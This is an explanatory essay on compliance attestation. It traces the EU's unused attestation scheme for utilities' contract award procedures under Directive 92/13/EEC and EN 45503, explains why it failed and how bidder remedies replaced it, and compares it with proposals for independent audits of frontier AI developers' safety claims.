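# Attestation of compliance: from European public purchasing to AI developers' safety practices

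## What an attestation says, who signs it and who relies on it

An attestation is a signed statement that named practices met a named standard on a given date or over a given period. Companies and public bodies issue attestations for readers who could not watch the work, such as a supermarket that wants to know how a supplier handles food, or a bank about to give its customers' records to a data centre. These readers want assurance, the degree of justified confidence that an examination gives to someone who did not carry it out.

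The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/13/EEC* (1992) let water, energy, transport and telecommunications purchasers have an independent person examine how they awarded contracts. A purchaser that passed could state in its contract notices that on a given date "its contract award procedures and practices were in conformity with Community law". Hardly any purchasers used the scheme, and the European Union abolished it in 2007. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar idea in *Frontier AI Auditing* for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They argue that outside examiners with access to confidential material should check these companies' safety claims, and that governments should require such audits when they buy AI.

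The line from the contract notice has all the parts an attestation needs: whose practices it covers, which practices, the standard (here, purchasing law) and the date. If any of these is missing, a reader can't tell what would make the statement false.

### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

In everyday speech, people use these words interchangeably with attestation. The usual reference for distinguishing them is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies. (Conformity means that what an organisation did agrees with what the standard requires.) In that vocabulary, attestation comes last. Somebody collects evidence, somebody reviews it and decides whether it demonstrates that the organisation meets the requirements, and only then does somebody issue a statement.

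Suppose a small company makes ice cream and wants to sell it to a supermarket chain.

| Term | Meaning | At the ice-cream maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Measuring a characteristic by a set procedure | A laboratory looks for listeria in a tub from Tuesday's batch |
| Audit | Gathering information and comparing it with requirements fixed beforehand | An examiner reads the temperature logs, watches a shift and compares both with a food-safety standard |
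| Attestation | Issuing a statement that the organisation has met the requirements | Somebody signs a statement that on 3 March the plant's hygiene practices met the standard |
| Certification | Attestation by an independent body | The signature is the outside examiner's |
| Accreditation | Attestation about the examiner | A recognised authority confirms that the examiner is competent and impartial |

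Testing and auditing produce evidence, which the supermarket may never see. A clean laboratory result becomes an attestation only when somebody decides that it satisfies a requirement and signs a statement saying so. An audit can also end without an attestation if the examiner finds that the plant falls short. Accreditation concerns the examiner's fitness to judge ice-cream plants, so the supermarket can learn nothing about this particular plant from it.

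Certificates also cover products less often than shoppers might think. People mostly associate certification with standards for management systems, according to *What is certification?* (2021), a page from IAF, then an international forum for accreditation. These include standards for information security and food safety. A certificate of this kind covers how a company organises and controls its work, and the examiner who signs it need not have tested any of the company's products.

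Attestations of every kind have two limits. First, according to ISO/IEC, the assurance they convey is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. If the ice cream makes somebody ill, any claim has to rest on a contract or on the general law. Second, attestations can go out of date. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has terms for repeating the examination (surveillance) and for suspending or withdrawing a statement that no longer holds, but a scheme has to provide for these steps and somebody has to carry them out. An annual visit may be enough for ice cream, but AI models, the software around them and the ways people use them change so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

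### The three possible signers

The organisation can sign for itself, its customer can sign, or an independent examiner can. ISO/IEC call these first, second and third parties.

An organisation that signs a self-attestation knows more than anyone else about its own practices. The ice-cream maker has every temperature log, including the unfavourable ones. It also has the most to gain from a favourable statement, since the supermarket's order depends on that statement. Brundage and colleagues describe the same conflict at frontier developers, which compete on capability and speed while deciding whether their own models are too risky to release. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their checks or approve a release early. A self-attestation can also be sincere but wrong, because people who work closely together may talk themselves out of their doubts, and a developer may not foresee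 what strangers will do with its model.

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by a consultant or other outside body that acts for the organisation and under its control is still first-party work, so the resulting attestation is a self-attestation, not an independent one. The technical dictionary Electropedia, in its entry *first-party attestation*, rejects the term "self-certification" because readers may confuse it with certification by an outside body.

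A customer knows how it intends to use the product, which the maker may not, and it can make access to records a condition of the purchase. ISO/IEC put government purchasing organisations in this group and, less obviously, consumer groups and regulators that protect the public. The customer's interests are mixed. A supermarket suffers if its ice cream poisons people, but it also wants the ice cream cheaply and before summer, and once it has signed the contract it has a reason to defend that decision. The vocabulary has a name for a self-attestation ("declaration") and names for the independent kinds, but none for a customer's attestation, probably because customers inspect suppliers for their own purposes and seldom sign anything for other people to rely on.

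The independent examiner starts out knowing the least. It sees only what the organisation shows it and what it can find for itself. This is a serious handicap at frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators can only put questions to a model and read its answers, without seeing its internal workings. Developers who share confidential information usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. An examiner who works with several companies has one advantage over all of them, because it can compare their practices.

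The examiner earns a fee, often from the company it examines, and may earn another the next year. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An examiner can be independent without being impartial. The ice-cream plant's examiner, for example, takes no orders from the plant but would like to be hired again. However, an examiner whose certificates turn out to be worthless should eventually lose the trust its business depends on, though this may take a long time if failures are rare or hard to trace.

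### What purchasers and AI developers would be attesting to

European purchasing rules require public bodies and utilities to advertise contracts above a certain value, publish the criteria they will use to choose, and treat all bidders equally. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) also forbids public authorities from designing a purchase to narrow competition artificially. Its companion, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/25/EU* (2014), covers water, energy, transport and postal services, where an operator may hold exclusive rights over a network and so face little commercial pressure to buy well. Public purchasing is about 15% of the EU's GDP, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* (2026), which announced a plan to replace the existing rules with a single regulation.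 In late October 2026 the plan was still with the EU's lawmakers, as FSFE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026), a statement by a free-software association, noted, and the 2014 directives remained in force.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2006) gives several reasons why purchasers break these rules. They may want to favour a local or national firm, or a company in which they own a stake, or, at worst, they may be corrupt. The gravest breach is to give a contract to one firm without any competition. A Swedish analysis of 600 cases, which the report cites, found this to be by far the most common problem. Firms that lost out often saw little point in suing, because a court would usually leave a signed contract in place.

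Purchasers also make honest mistakes. The European Court of Auditors' annual report for 2024 found that errors were concentrated in payments whose recipients must often follow complex rules, including purchasing rules. *ECA Report for 2024 Financial Year* (Wahl, 2025) lists breaches of purchasing rules among the most common errors in EU spending. An examiner of purchasing procedures therefore looks for both favouritism and mistakes, and mistakes are much easier for a purchaser to admit.

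The most likely reader of a purchaser's attestation is a firm deciding whether to bid. Preparing a bid costs money, so a foreign firm that suspects the purchaser has already chosen a local rival will not bid.

A frontier developer's safety practices are the steps it says it takes, or is legally required to take, to limit serious harm from its models. Before release, staff test whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. If it could, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The developer also protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Somebody with the authority then decides whether to release the model, and the developer reports any incidents that follow. Many developers describe these steps in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which risks the company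 tests for, which results trigger which safeguards, and who decides. The research organisation METR compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Brundage and colleagues say that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need to know whether developers keep such promises. A hospital choosing a model cannot test it for weapons knowledge, and an insurer must price a risk it cannot inspect. If nobody can check, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. A credible attestation would let buyers tell the two apart, though how well depends on exactly what the signer attests to.

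### Procedure followed, safeguard effective, model safe

The ice-cream maker could tell the supermarket that its staff followed the hygiene plan, that its pasteuriser kills listeria, or that its ice cream is safe to eat. One of these claims can be true when another is false. Staff may heat every batch to the temperature in the plan but use a thermometer that reads five degrees too high, so listeria survives. The pasteuriser may work, but bacteria may get in later on the packing line. Or the ice cream may be free of harmful bacteria but contain nuts that aren't on the label.

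When a frontier developer says "we followed our procedure", it claims that it ran the tests its framework requires, at the time the framework specifies, and that the right people approved the release. Complete and genuine records can largely settle whether this is true. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes outside reviews of whether companies follow their frameworks, and treats the adequacy of those frameworks as a separate subject. The separation is sensible because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

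"Our safeguards work" is a claim about cause and effect, for example that a filter stops people who want help with a pathogen. Minutes of meetings cannot establish that. Somebody has to attack the filter, and the result applies only to the attackers, methods and model version in that trial. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms the truth of claims about past events or results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An auditor could verify that a filter blocked every attack in a March trial, but the claim that it will stop a determined biologist in June needs validation, and the auditor could honestly attest only that this claim is plausible.

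The claim "the model is safe" is far wider. It covers every serious harm, including harms nobody has tested for, and assumes an agreed level of acceptable risk. Safety frameworks are narrower. In the METR comparison, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). A model could therefore satisfy everything in Meta's framework and still be dangerously good at manipulating people. The model is also not the only source of risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if a company uses it only internally, and they warn against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from tests of one component.

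European purchasing law mainly required the first kind of statement. A utility complied if it advertised its contract, published its criteria and treated bidders alike, even if the pumps it bought broke down a year later. With AI, the public mostly cares about the third kind, and may well believe a signer has offered it when the signer has offered only the first. Auditors call this problem the expectations gap, which Brundage and colleagues define as the difference between what people believe an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job that auditors have.

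Careful wording narrows the gap, but it is difficult with safety frameworks because some of their procedures include a required result. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, requires "robust and effective safeguards" before the company deploys a model above a certain level of capability. An officer who attests that OpenAI followed this framework could mean that the safeguards are effective, or only that the responsible people reviewed them and judged them effective. Records can show only the second. Whoever drafts the attestation has to choose between these meanings, and a reader should assume the weaker one unless the wording rules it out.

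## The European procedure, step by step

The law fixed the sentence that attestors had to use under the European scheme. The Council of the European Communities set up the scheme in Articles 3 to 7 of Directive 92/13/EEC, which fill less than a page, and left the working details to a European standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted that standard, EN 45503, in November 1995. An English catalogue lists it as CEN/CENELEC's *Attestation Standard for the assessment of contract award procedures* (1996). The Austrian law gazette printed the German text, CEN/CENELEC's *Bescheinigungs-Norm für die Bewertung der Auftragsvergabeverfahren von Auftraggebern* (1996), in September 1997.

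### A voluntary scheme with an independent examiner

The scheme required third-party attestation. Under Article 6, attestors had to be independent of the contracting entities and "completely objective", and had to offer guarantees of their qualifications and experience. A purchaser therefore could not sign its own attestation. The scheme is easy to mistake for self-certification because purchasers decided whether to take part and published the result in their own contract notices. The directive's preamble also calls the published sentence a "declaration", which is the word ISO/IEC now use for a self-attestation.

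The scheme was voluntary for purchasers, but Article 3 obliged every member state to give them access to an attestation system, which could be another state's. Article 4 allowed a purchaser to have its "procedures and practices" examined periodically, meaning its own rules for buying and what its staff did when they awarded actual contracts. Article 5 covered the attestor's report, the correction of faults and the sentence for the notices. Article 7 made Articles 4 to 6 essential requirements for any European standard on the subject, so CEN and CENELEC could add detail but could not drop the independence requirement.

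The scheme covered only contracting entities, the directive's name for utilities and other purchasers in its four sectors. Coverage depended on a purchaser's activity, and many purchasers were private companies. The British list in the Treasury's *The Utilities Contracts (Amendment) Regulations 2001* (2001) includes companies appointed to supply water and companies with an electricity licence. A private water company could therefore seek an attestation, but a town council buying school desks could not, because its purchases came under a separate 1989 directive that had no such scheme.

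An attestation gave the purchaser only the right to publish the sentence. It gave no legal protection, so losing bidders could still challenge the purchaser's decisions, and the European Commission could still demand that the purchaser correct a clear breach.

### Becoming an attestor

Before examining anyone, an attestor needed accreditation from a body that the state had set up or chosen. CEN/CENELEC asked applicants for three years' experience of purchasing procedures and practices, at least some of it from the previous two years. It also asked for a higher-education diploma, or three more years of experience in its place. Applicants then had to pass written or oral examinations on the standard, the two European directives behind it and the national law. They also had to show that they understood how to assess conformity and how purchasing works.

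The independence rule excluded anyone with a commercial, financial or other interest that could lead to bias. Government officials could act as attestors only if they worked for an organisation whose operations were demonstrably independent of the public administration. Firms could also obtain accreditation if they employed at least one qualified attestor and protected their staff from control by people with a commercial interest in the result.

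Applicants had to declare their interests to the accreditation body, which kept a register of attestors that any interested person could consult. Each entry gave the attestor's education, experience, insurance cover and declared interests. The accreditation body had to strike attestors off for breaking the standard's rules, leaking confidential information, behaving unprofessionally or letting their competence lapse. It could also order a new assessment if, for example, a firm's staff changed.

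These conditions are fairly demanding on paper, but the rule requiring three years of recent experience in this kind of purchasing probably limited attestors mostly to people who had worked for utilities, their suppliers or their consultants. An attestor could be independent of the water company under examination and still come from the same small professional circle, which included potential future clients.

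A state also had to accept attestors accredited elsewhere if they knew its purchasing law and the language of the examination, so a country with few utilities could manage without training its own.

### Choosing the attestor and agreeing the plan

The purchaser chose its attestor, as CEN/CENELEC's definition of attestation specified. CEN/CENELEC set no rule on fees, so the purchaser would presumably have paid. They also set no limit on how often a purchaser could hire the same person or how much of an attestor's income could come from one client. An attestor could therefore meet every condition for accreditation and still have a reason to please the purchaser.

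The standard let only the purchaser object to an attestor, on the grounds that its independence or impartiality was in doubt. Firms bidding for contracts had no such right, although a lenient attestor would have harmed them more than the purchaser. An accreditation body could have assigned attestors from its register. That would have removed the problem of purchasers choosing their own, but they might have been even less willing to open their files to someone they had not picked.

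The two sides then agreed on a plan. It was supposed to name the attestors, the departments they would examine, the documents they would use, and the dates and places of their visits. It also covered the language of the work, meetings with management, confidentiality and the delivery date of the report. Most of this is routine for an audit, except that the plan was also supposed to include the number of contracts to examine, so the examiner and the purchaser had to agree on that number.

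### Checking the written procedures

The attestor first established that the purchaser had a purchasing procedure and was using it. If outside agents bought on the purchaser's behalf, the attestor also had to examine the agents' procedures and the purchaser's instructions to them. Otherwise a utility could have kept questionable purchases out of the review by assigning them to agents.

CEN/CENELEC supplied a long checklist of what the written procedure should contain. It follows a purchase from beginning to end:

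- Staff need a method for deciding which contracts fall under the rules, and they must not split a contract artificially to bring it below the financial threshold.
- If they exclude a contract from the rules or skip the call for competition, they must keep a record of the reasons.
- Technical specifications may not name a particular brand unless no other description is precise enough, and then only with the words "or equivalent".
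- Nobody may publish details of a contract locally before the notice goes to the *Official Journal*, and the purchaser must be able to prove when it sent the notice.
- Selected bidders must receive their invitations at the same time and in writing.
- Where price alone does not decide the award, the purchaser must list all its criteria for the bidders, in descending order of importance if possible.
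- The purchaser must send off an award notice within two months.

An attestor can answer most of these points by reading the purchaser's manual, for example by checking whether it contains a rule against splitting contracts. This check is quick and fairly objective, but a purchaser could pass this stage with a well-written manual that none of its staff had read.

The checklist was a summary for the attestor and imposed no duties on the purchaser. Attestors assessed compliance against the national law that implemented the European rules, which the standard made their main concern. Completing the checklist was therefore not enough if the attestor missed a breach of that law.

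### Sampling the contracts

The attestor checked whether staff followed the manual by examining a sample of contracts, including some already awarded and some still being awarded. CEN/CENELEC divided the contracts into four categories and required at least three from each category the purchaser had. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | What the attestor had to establish | Example at a water company |
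| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully under the purchasing rules | That the purchaser followed the rules | Building a pumping station |
| Below the financial threshold | Only that the contract was really small enough to escape the rules | Repairing an office roof |
| Excluded from the rules | Only that the exclusion was justified | Buying water from a neighbouring company |
| Partly excluded | That the purchaser followed the rules where they applied | A single contract for bought-in water and new meters |

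The second and third categories are important because a purchaser that gives a contract to one firm without competition has a reason to record it as too small or exempt. An attestor who looked only at advertised contracts would never see it. The thresholds left plenty of room for such evasion. In 2001, according to the Treasury, the rules covered British water companies' building contracts only if they were worth the equivalent of at least 5 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account.

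However, the attestor had to examine few contracts. A purchaser with contracts in all four categories could obtain its certificate after the attestor examined twelve, and for six of those the attestor checked only whether they fell outside the rules. The minimum was the same whether a utility awarded ten large contracts a year or five hundred.

The purchaser also helped decide on any increase. Under the German text, the purchaser considers the number of contracts in each category after discussion with the attestor, and an annex advises the two to agree on the sample size. This is partly practical, because only the purchaser knows at the outset how many contracts it has and of what kind. An attestor could presumably refuse to accept a sample that was too small, but the purchaser had chosen the attestor, and the rules allowed a sample of three.

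The sampling clause had no rule about who picked the contracts. An annex gives the odds of finding a breach in samples of three to ten contracts. Those odds assume random selection, which the clause did not require. If the water company's purchasing manager chose three contracts, the attestor could have accepted them without breaking any explicit rule. A good attestor would have insisted on seeing the full list and drawing the sample from it.

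The guidance on what to look for in the files has a further gap. For contracts fully under the rules, the standard gives specific instructions on two subjects: whether the purchaser recorded and reported its reasons for skipping a call for competition, and whether it had selection criteria for bidders, followed them and admitted enough bidders for adequate competition. Beyond that, attestors had to decide for themselves which areas mattered most. This part has no separate instruction on the scoring of bids, where a purchaser can quietly favour a local firm. Oddly, the standard is more thorough about purchasers under a lighter alternative regime, listing nine subjects, including the basis on which they awarded contracts.

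### From the first report to the certificate

After the examination, the attestor wrote a preliminary report that set out the faults, the evidence and a decision on whether the purchaser complied with the law. The purchaser could comment on the report and then had to correct the faults. Under Article 5 of the directive, attestors could not issue an attestation until they were satisfied that the purchaser had corrected the irregularities and taken measures to prevent them from happening again.

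The CEN/CENELEC standard is looser on this point. It makes the purchaser responsible for correcting a fault "or" its cause, and says the two sides should complete the correction and a follow-up check by an agreed date. A purchaser that had failed to send an award notice could take this to mean that it may send the notice late without changing its office routine. The directive rules out that reading, and the standard gives priority to the law.

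The meaning of "corrected" is less clear for a contract that a purchaser had already signed unlawfully. Under the directive, national law determined what happened to such contracts, and states could limit the remedy to damages, so the attestor had no obvious way to insist that the purchaser cancel the contract and start again. The attestor could probably demand only that the purchaser change its procedure for the future. The courts do not seem to have settled the point. The Nordic Procurement Enforcement Legal Research Project's *Examination*, a legal database page that reproduces this paragraph of Article 5, lists no EU cases under it.

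The attestor had to give the purchaser a signed and dated final report within two weeks of the last correction. The report had to include the names of the purchaser and attestor, references to the standard and the relevant laws, and the sample size. It did not have to repeat the faults from the preliminary report. The attestor then issued the certificate, which could contain only the prescribed sentence.

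Both reports and the certificate went to the purchaser. The standard did not require anyone to send the reports to bidders, the accreditation body or the public. Attestors also had to keep commercial and operational information confidential, and the accreditation body had to strike off those who did not. A purchaser that failed the examination, or abandoned it after a damning preliminary report, could try again with another attestor, and outsiders had no way of finding out about the first attempt.

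Keeping the findings private gave managers less reason to hide honest mistakes, which made the arrangement a sensible way to help a willing purchaser improve. It was less useful to a firm deciding whether to bid, because the firm saw the same sentence whether the attestor had found one late notice or a habit of awarding contracts to friends.

The sentence had a blank only for a date, so it did not give the attestor's name or the sample size. A sceptical bidder could look up an attestor's qualifications and declared interests in the public register, but first had to find out who the attestor was. CEN/CENELEC could have solved this by adding a blank for the attestor's name to the certificate, although the directive's wording for the notices would also have needed changing.

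### Using the certificate for three years

The purchaser could use the certificate for three years from the day of issue. The directive allowed the purchaser to include the sentence in its notices in the *Official Journal*. The Treasury said British utilities could do so in advance notices of planned purchases, calls for competition, notices about lists of qualified suppliers, and award notices.

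Suppose an attestor examined a water company in spring 1998, looked at contracts from 1997 and issued the certificate on 1 July 1998. A pump manufacturer reading one of the company's notices in June 2001 would find a true statement about a date three years earlier, supported by a few four-year-old contracts. By then the purchasing manager might have left and the company might have a new owner.

If the purchasing procedure changed substantially, the CEN/CENELEC standard stated only that the purchaser "should" consider whether it needed a new attestation. In a standard, "should" marks a recommendation. The purchaser didn't have to tell the attestor about the change. The attestor didn't have to return during the three years, so the periodic examination in Article 4 amounted to a new certificate every three years for purchasers that wanted one.

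Neither the directive nor the standard contains a rule for withdrawing a certificate. The accreditation body could withdraw an attestor's accreditation, but the standard does not specify what happened to certificates the attestor had already issued. If the accreditation body had struck off the water company's attestor in 1999 for unprofessional conduct, nothing in the standard would have stopped the company from using its certificate until July 2001. A member state could have closed this gap, since the directive allowed states to add operational details to those in the standard, but the British regulation of 2001 did not close it.

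The prescribed wording made the gap worse. In the English version, the purchaser states that it "has obtained an attestation" of conformity on a certain date. If the purchaser began to break the rules in 1999, the statement stayed true because it concerned 1998. It would stay true even if a court later found that the attestor had been wrong about 1998, because the purchaser had still obtained an attestation. A bidder who had relied on the statement would have found it hard to show that the purchaser had published anything false.

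The scheme gives suppliers one modest role. An annex to the standard recommends a forum where attestors would regularly compare how they interpreted the rules, with unrestricted access for representatives of purchasers and suppliers. The forum was meant to make results comparable across attestors, but it had no power to hear complaints about particular certificates.

### How Austria and the United Kingdom adopted the scheme

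CEN and CENELEC's rules required their members in eighteen countries to adopt EN 45503 as a national standard by July 1996. Making it law was a separate step, which governments took in different ways.

Austria published the whole standard as an annex to an ordinance in its law gazette on 5 September 1997. Standards bodies usually sell their texts, but this let utilities, attestors and suspicious bidders read the full procedure for free. The Nationalrat, the lower house of Austria's parliament, kept the scheme when it passed a new Federal Procurement Act in 2002. Although the purchaser picks the attestor, the act places attestation in a chapter on control from outside the state, between the Commission's mechanism for correcting clear breaches and the European conciliation procedure.

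In July 2001, more than nine years after the Council adopted the directive, the British Treasury added one short regulation, 31A, to the existing rules for utilities. A utility could then publish the prescribed sentence if it had an attestation from an independent person or body accredited in any participating European state. The United Kingdom therefore did not need its own accreditation body, and a British water company could in principle have hired an attestor accredited in Vienna who knew British purchasing law and worked in English.

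Regulation 31A also presumed that any attestation system set up under EN 45503 met the directive's requirements. British utilities therefore did not have to argue about whether a foreign system was good enough, but a system with all the weaknesses of the standard would count as sufficient unless somebody proved otherwise. The drafters seem to have spent little time on the subject. They dated the directive's publication to October 1990, more than a year too early, and misnumbered the British version of the standard as 4550.

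*The Utilities Contracts Regulations 2006*, which replaced the older British rules in most of the country, kept a definition of the attestation system and included a separate regulation on attestation. They came into force in January 2006, the year before the European Union abolished the scheme. CEN/CENELEC did not withdraw the standard until 30 July 2009.

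## Why purchasers did not use it, and what enforced the rules instead

The European Commission reviewed how bidders could enforce purchasing law and found that, by 2006, purchasers had "almost never" used attestation. It blamed their lack of interest. The Commission gave no figure, and no country seems to have published a count of its certificates or accredited attestors. In the proposal that followed, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)195* (2006), the Commission described the scheme simply as unused.

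The people consulted, including bidders, also pointed to a defect in the certificate itself. An attestation guaranteed nothing about purchases made after its date, so it could not stop a dissatisfied bidder from going to court over the next contract.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on little testimony from purchasers. According to EU Monitor, 543 companies on a business panel answered the Commission's questionnaire, but only 16 purchasers answered theirs. Slow adoption by member states may also have contributed, but it can't fully explain why purchasers didn't use the scheme, because the Commission made no exception for Austria, which had the scheme in its law by 1997.

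*Directive 2007/66/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007) abolished the scheme in December 2007. According to its preamble, attestation was "virtually unused" and could not prevent many breaches. Member states also had to keep accredited bodies permanently available, and without demand the cost was no longer justified. The Commission had already predicted that repeal would make almost no difference to enforcement.

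None of this is evidence that attestors made mistakes. Testing for that would have required comparing certificates with later court rulings against the same purchasers, and there were too few certificates. The small samples and the purchaser's freedom to choose its attestor are reasons to doubt the examinations, but they don't explain why purchasers didn't use attestation, since a stricter scheme, with fifty contracts drawn at random and an attestor chosen by lot, might have attracted even fewer purchasers.

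### What a purchaser stood to gain

A water company that opened its files got only one sentence in its notices in return. That sentence was no defence in court, and lawmakers probably never meant it to be. Attestation was already part of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive coordinating the laws, regulations and administrative provisions* (1990). An official summary, CORDIS's *Procurement procedures*, lists attestation separately from remedies at national level, which suggests that the Commission saw it as an addition to lawsuits. The French senator Laucournet (1993), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires économiques*, thought it obvious that attestation did not release states from their duty to let individual firms bring complaints. None of the four articles in the French bill he was examining set up attestation.

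Many purchasers also faced little risk of being sued. In 2002, according to the European Commission, bidders in the fifteen member states brought 2,658 actions before contracts were signed, about 2.5% of the number of calls for tender. In the United Kingdom they brought two, against nearly 12,000 calls. Claims for damages were even rarer. The eight countries with figures reported 28 in total, and two of those countries had included three years of claims. These numbers cover public bodies as well as utilities, but they suggest that even complete legal protection would have been worth little to a British water company. Such protection would have been worth more in Finland, where nearly one call for tender in ten led to an action, but the certificate did not offer it there either.

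Bidders had little reason to favour purchasers that held a certificate. Suppose a pump manufacturer spends €20,000 on preparing a bid, would earn €200,000 from the contract, and has a one-in-five chance of winning if the competition is fair. The bid is then worth €40,000 on average, before the cost of preparing it. If the purchaser has already chosen a local rival, the bid is worth nothing. The manufacturer should therefore bid whenever it thinks the competition is more likely fair than not. A certificate changes its decision only by raising its estimate of the chance of a fair competition from below 50% to above 50%, and a sentence about a few contracts from years ago would seldom do that.

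Foreign suppliers, the firms most likely to need reassurance, were also a small group. Cross-border purchases made up only about 10% of public purchasing in the EU, as Liisa Koskinen noted in 2006 in the bulletin of EIPA, a European training institute for civil servants. Domestic suppliers would often have known a utility's reputation already. And if the certificate attracted an extra foreign bid, a utility without competitors had little reason to care about getting a lower price.

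### Why silence never looked bad

The economic argument known as unravelling, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed in 1981, predicts the opposite of what happened. It applies when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. If sellers can prove quality cheaply, those with the best goods will. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, which gives the next best a reason to come forward, and so on until buyers assume that any seller who stays silent has the worst goods.

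Among purchasers, for example, five water companies might award between 60% and 100% of their contracts properly. Bidders know the five percentages but not which company each belongs to, so they assume that any company that has not certified is average. In the table, each company decides whether to certify after the better ones have done so.

| Company | Contracts awarded properly | What bidders assume if it stays silent | Gain from a certificate |
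| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| B | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| C | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| D | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| E | 60% | 60% | None |

If certificates are free, A to D all get one, and everybody knows why E has none. If a certificate costs the equivalent of 12 points of reputation, only A and B get one, and bidders can no longer tell C from E. If it costs the equivalent of more than 20 points, nobody applies.

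The argument assumes that bidders notice when the sentence is missing and know that the purchaser could have included it. Hardly any certificates had been issued, so a company without one looked like almost every other utility in Europe, and omitting the sentence carried no stigma. The first few companies to certify would have gained the least from being compared with uncertified ones, which made it hard for the scheme to get started.

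The argument also holds only if the proof distinguishes good performers from bad ones. But here company D could correct its faults and then publish the same sentence as company A. Laucournet had expected an attestation at least once a year, which would have kept the information more current than the three-year certificate did.

The assumption that a good reputation brings in business probably failed most badly. The argument concerns sellers, but a utility inviting bids is a buyer. A supermarket can refuse ice cream from an uncertified maker, but a pump manufacturer that refuses to bid to an uncertified water company loses the contract to a less demanding rival. Bidders were also in a poor position to make demands, since the European Commission found that some had suffered or feared retaliation for complaining. If bidders neither could nor would reward a certificate, the gains in the table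 shrink to almost nothing, and even a modest fee would deter every purchaser.

Frontier developers are sellers, so unravelling is more likely among them. A hospital or bank could require an attestation before buying, but it would still have to notice when a developer had none and care about the practices the attestation covered.

### The race to signature

The 1992 directive also let bidders challenge a purchaser before a court or another review body. This was the main way of enforcing the rules, but in most member states a wronged bidder could claim only damages once the purchaser had signed a contract. A purchaser that expected a challenge therefore had a reason to sign quickly, a practice known as the race to signature.

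Some national rules made the problem worse. In France, until 2000, bidders had to warn the purchaser before they went to court, and according to the European Commission the warning sometimes prompted the purchaser to sign the contract at once. In each group that answered the Commission's online consultation, between 50% and 57% said an early signature had deprived them of an effective remedy. On the Commission's business panel, 12% said so. The consultation's respondents had chosen to answer questions about legal remedies, while most of the panel had never bid for a public contract, so the true rate among bidders is probably between the two.

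Damages were a poor substitute. A bidder had to prove it had a serious chance of winning, which was especially difficult if there had been no competition. Even a successful claim often recovered no more than the cost of preparing the bid. About 10% of the panel members who answered the questions on damages had been involved in such a claim, and fewer than one in ten of those had won.

Austrian law left losing bidders no time to object, because the contract was concluded when the winner received notice of the award. In the *Alcatel* case the European Court of Justice ruled that losing bidders must be able to challenge an award before the purchaser concludes the contract. In a later case against Austria, as Koskinen recounts in EIPA's bulletin, the court added that purchasers must inform all bidders of the decision and then wait for a reasonable period. It did not set the length of that period,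 and member states interpreted the ruling differently, with some exempting utilities.

### Why auditors did not get the job

The European Commission considered using auditors more widely but rejected the idea early on. Public auditors already examined purchasers in most member states and could report breaches to the courts, but their audits were not systematic and usually came too late to correct a purchase before the contract was signed. Auditing every purchase before signature would have solved the timing problem but caused long delays and required a large staff. The Commission concluded that auditors could only supplement other kinds of enforcement.

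The Commission objected to the coverage and timing of audits. It did not argue that auditors missed breaches in the files they read. The same objections apply with more force to attestors, who might see a dozen contracts every three years and had no role in reporting breaches to a court. Auditors do have one advantage over bidders, because they can find a secret deal that no rival firm has heard of.

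The Commission also examined a plan for independent authorities that would take complaints from firms free of charge and press purchasers to correct their mistakes. Firms could have complained anonymously, which would have reduced their fear of retaliation. Most member states opposed the plan, and nobody could say how many complaints there would be or what the authorities would cost. The Commission instead chose a compulsory wait, which nearly everyone it consulted supported.

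### How losing bidders enforce the rules

The 2007 directive introduced a standstill period, a compulsory wait between the purchaser's award decision and the signing of the contract. The minimum is ten calendar days if the purchaser informs bidders by fax or electronically, and can be longer if it uses slower means. If a water company chooses a pump supplier on 1 June and emails the losing bidders that day with a summary of its reasons, it cannot sign until 12 June at the earliest. If a losing bidder applies for review on 10 June, the company must wait at least until the review body decides whether to keep the contract on hold.

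The directive gives this right to anyone who has or had an interest in winning the contract and whom an alleged breach has harmed or could harm. Such a firm knows the market and has money at stake. It also looks at the purchase in dispute, while it can still change the result, whereas an attestor's findings concerned older contracts. (A wait before the release of an AI model would need somebody with a comparable reason to object.)

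A standstill period doesn't help if the purchaser makes a secret deal with one supplier. For these cases, the European Parliament and Council provided that an independent review body should in principle declare the contract ineffective, so that the parties stop performing it. National law determines whether this cancels only the remaining obligations or undoes the contract from the start. The review body may keep a contract in force for overriding reasons of general interest, but the purchaser must then face another penalty, such as a fine or a shorter contract. The review body should also in principle declare a contract ineffective if the purchaser signed it during the standstill period and broke the purchasing rules in a way that reduced the complaining bidder's chances.

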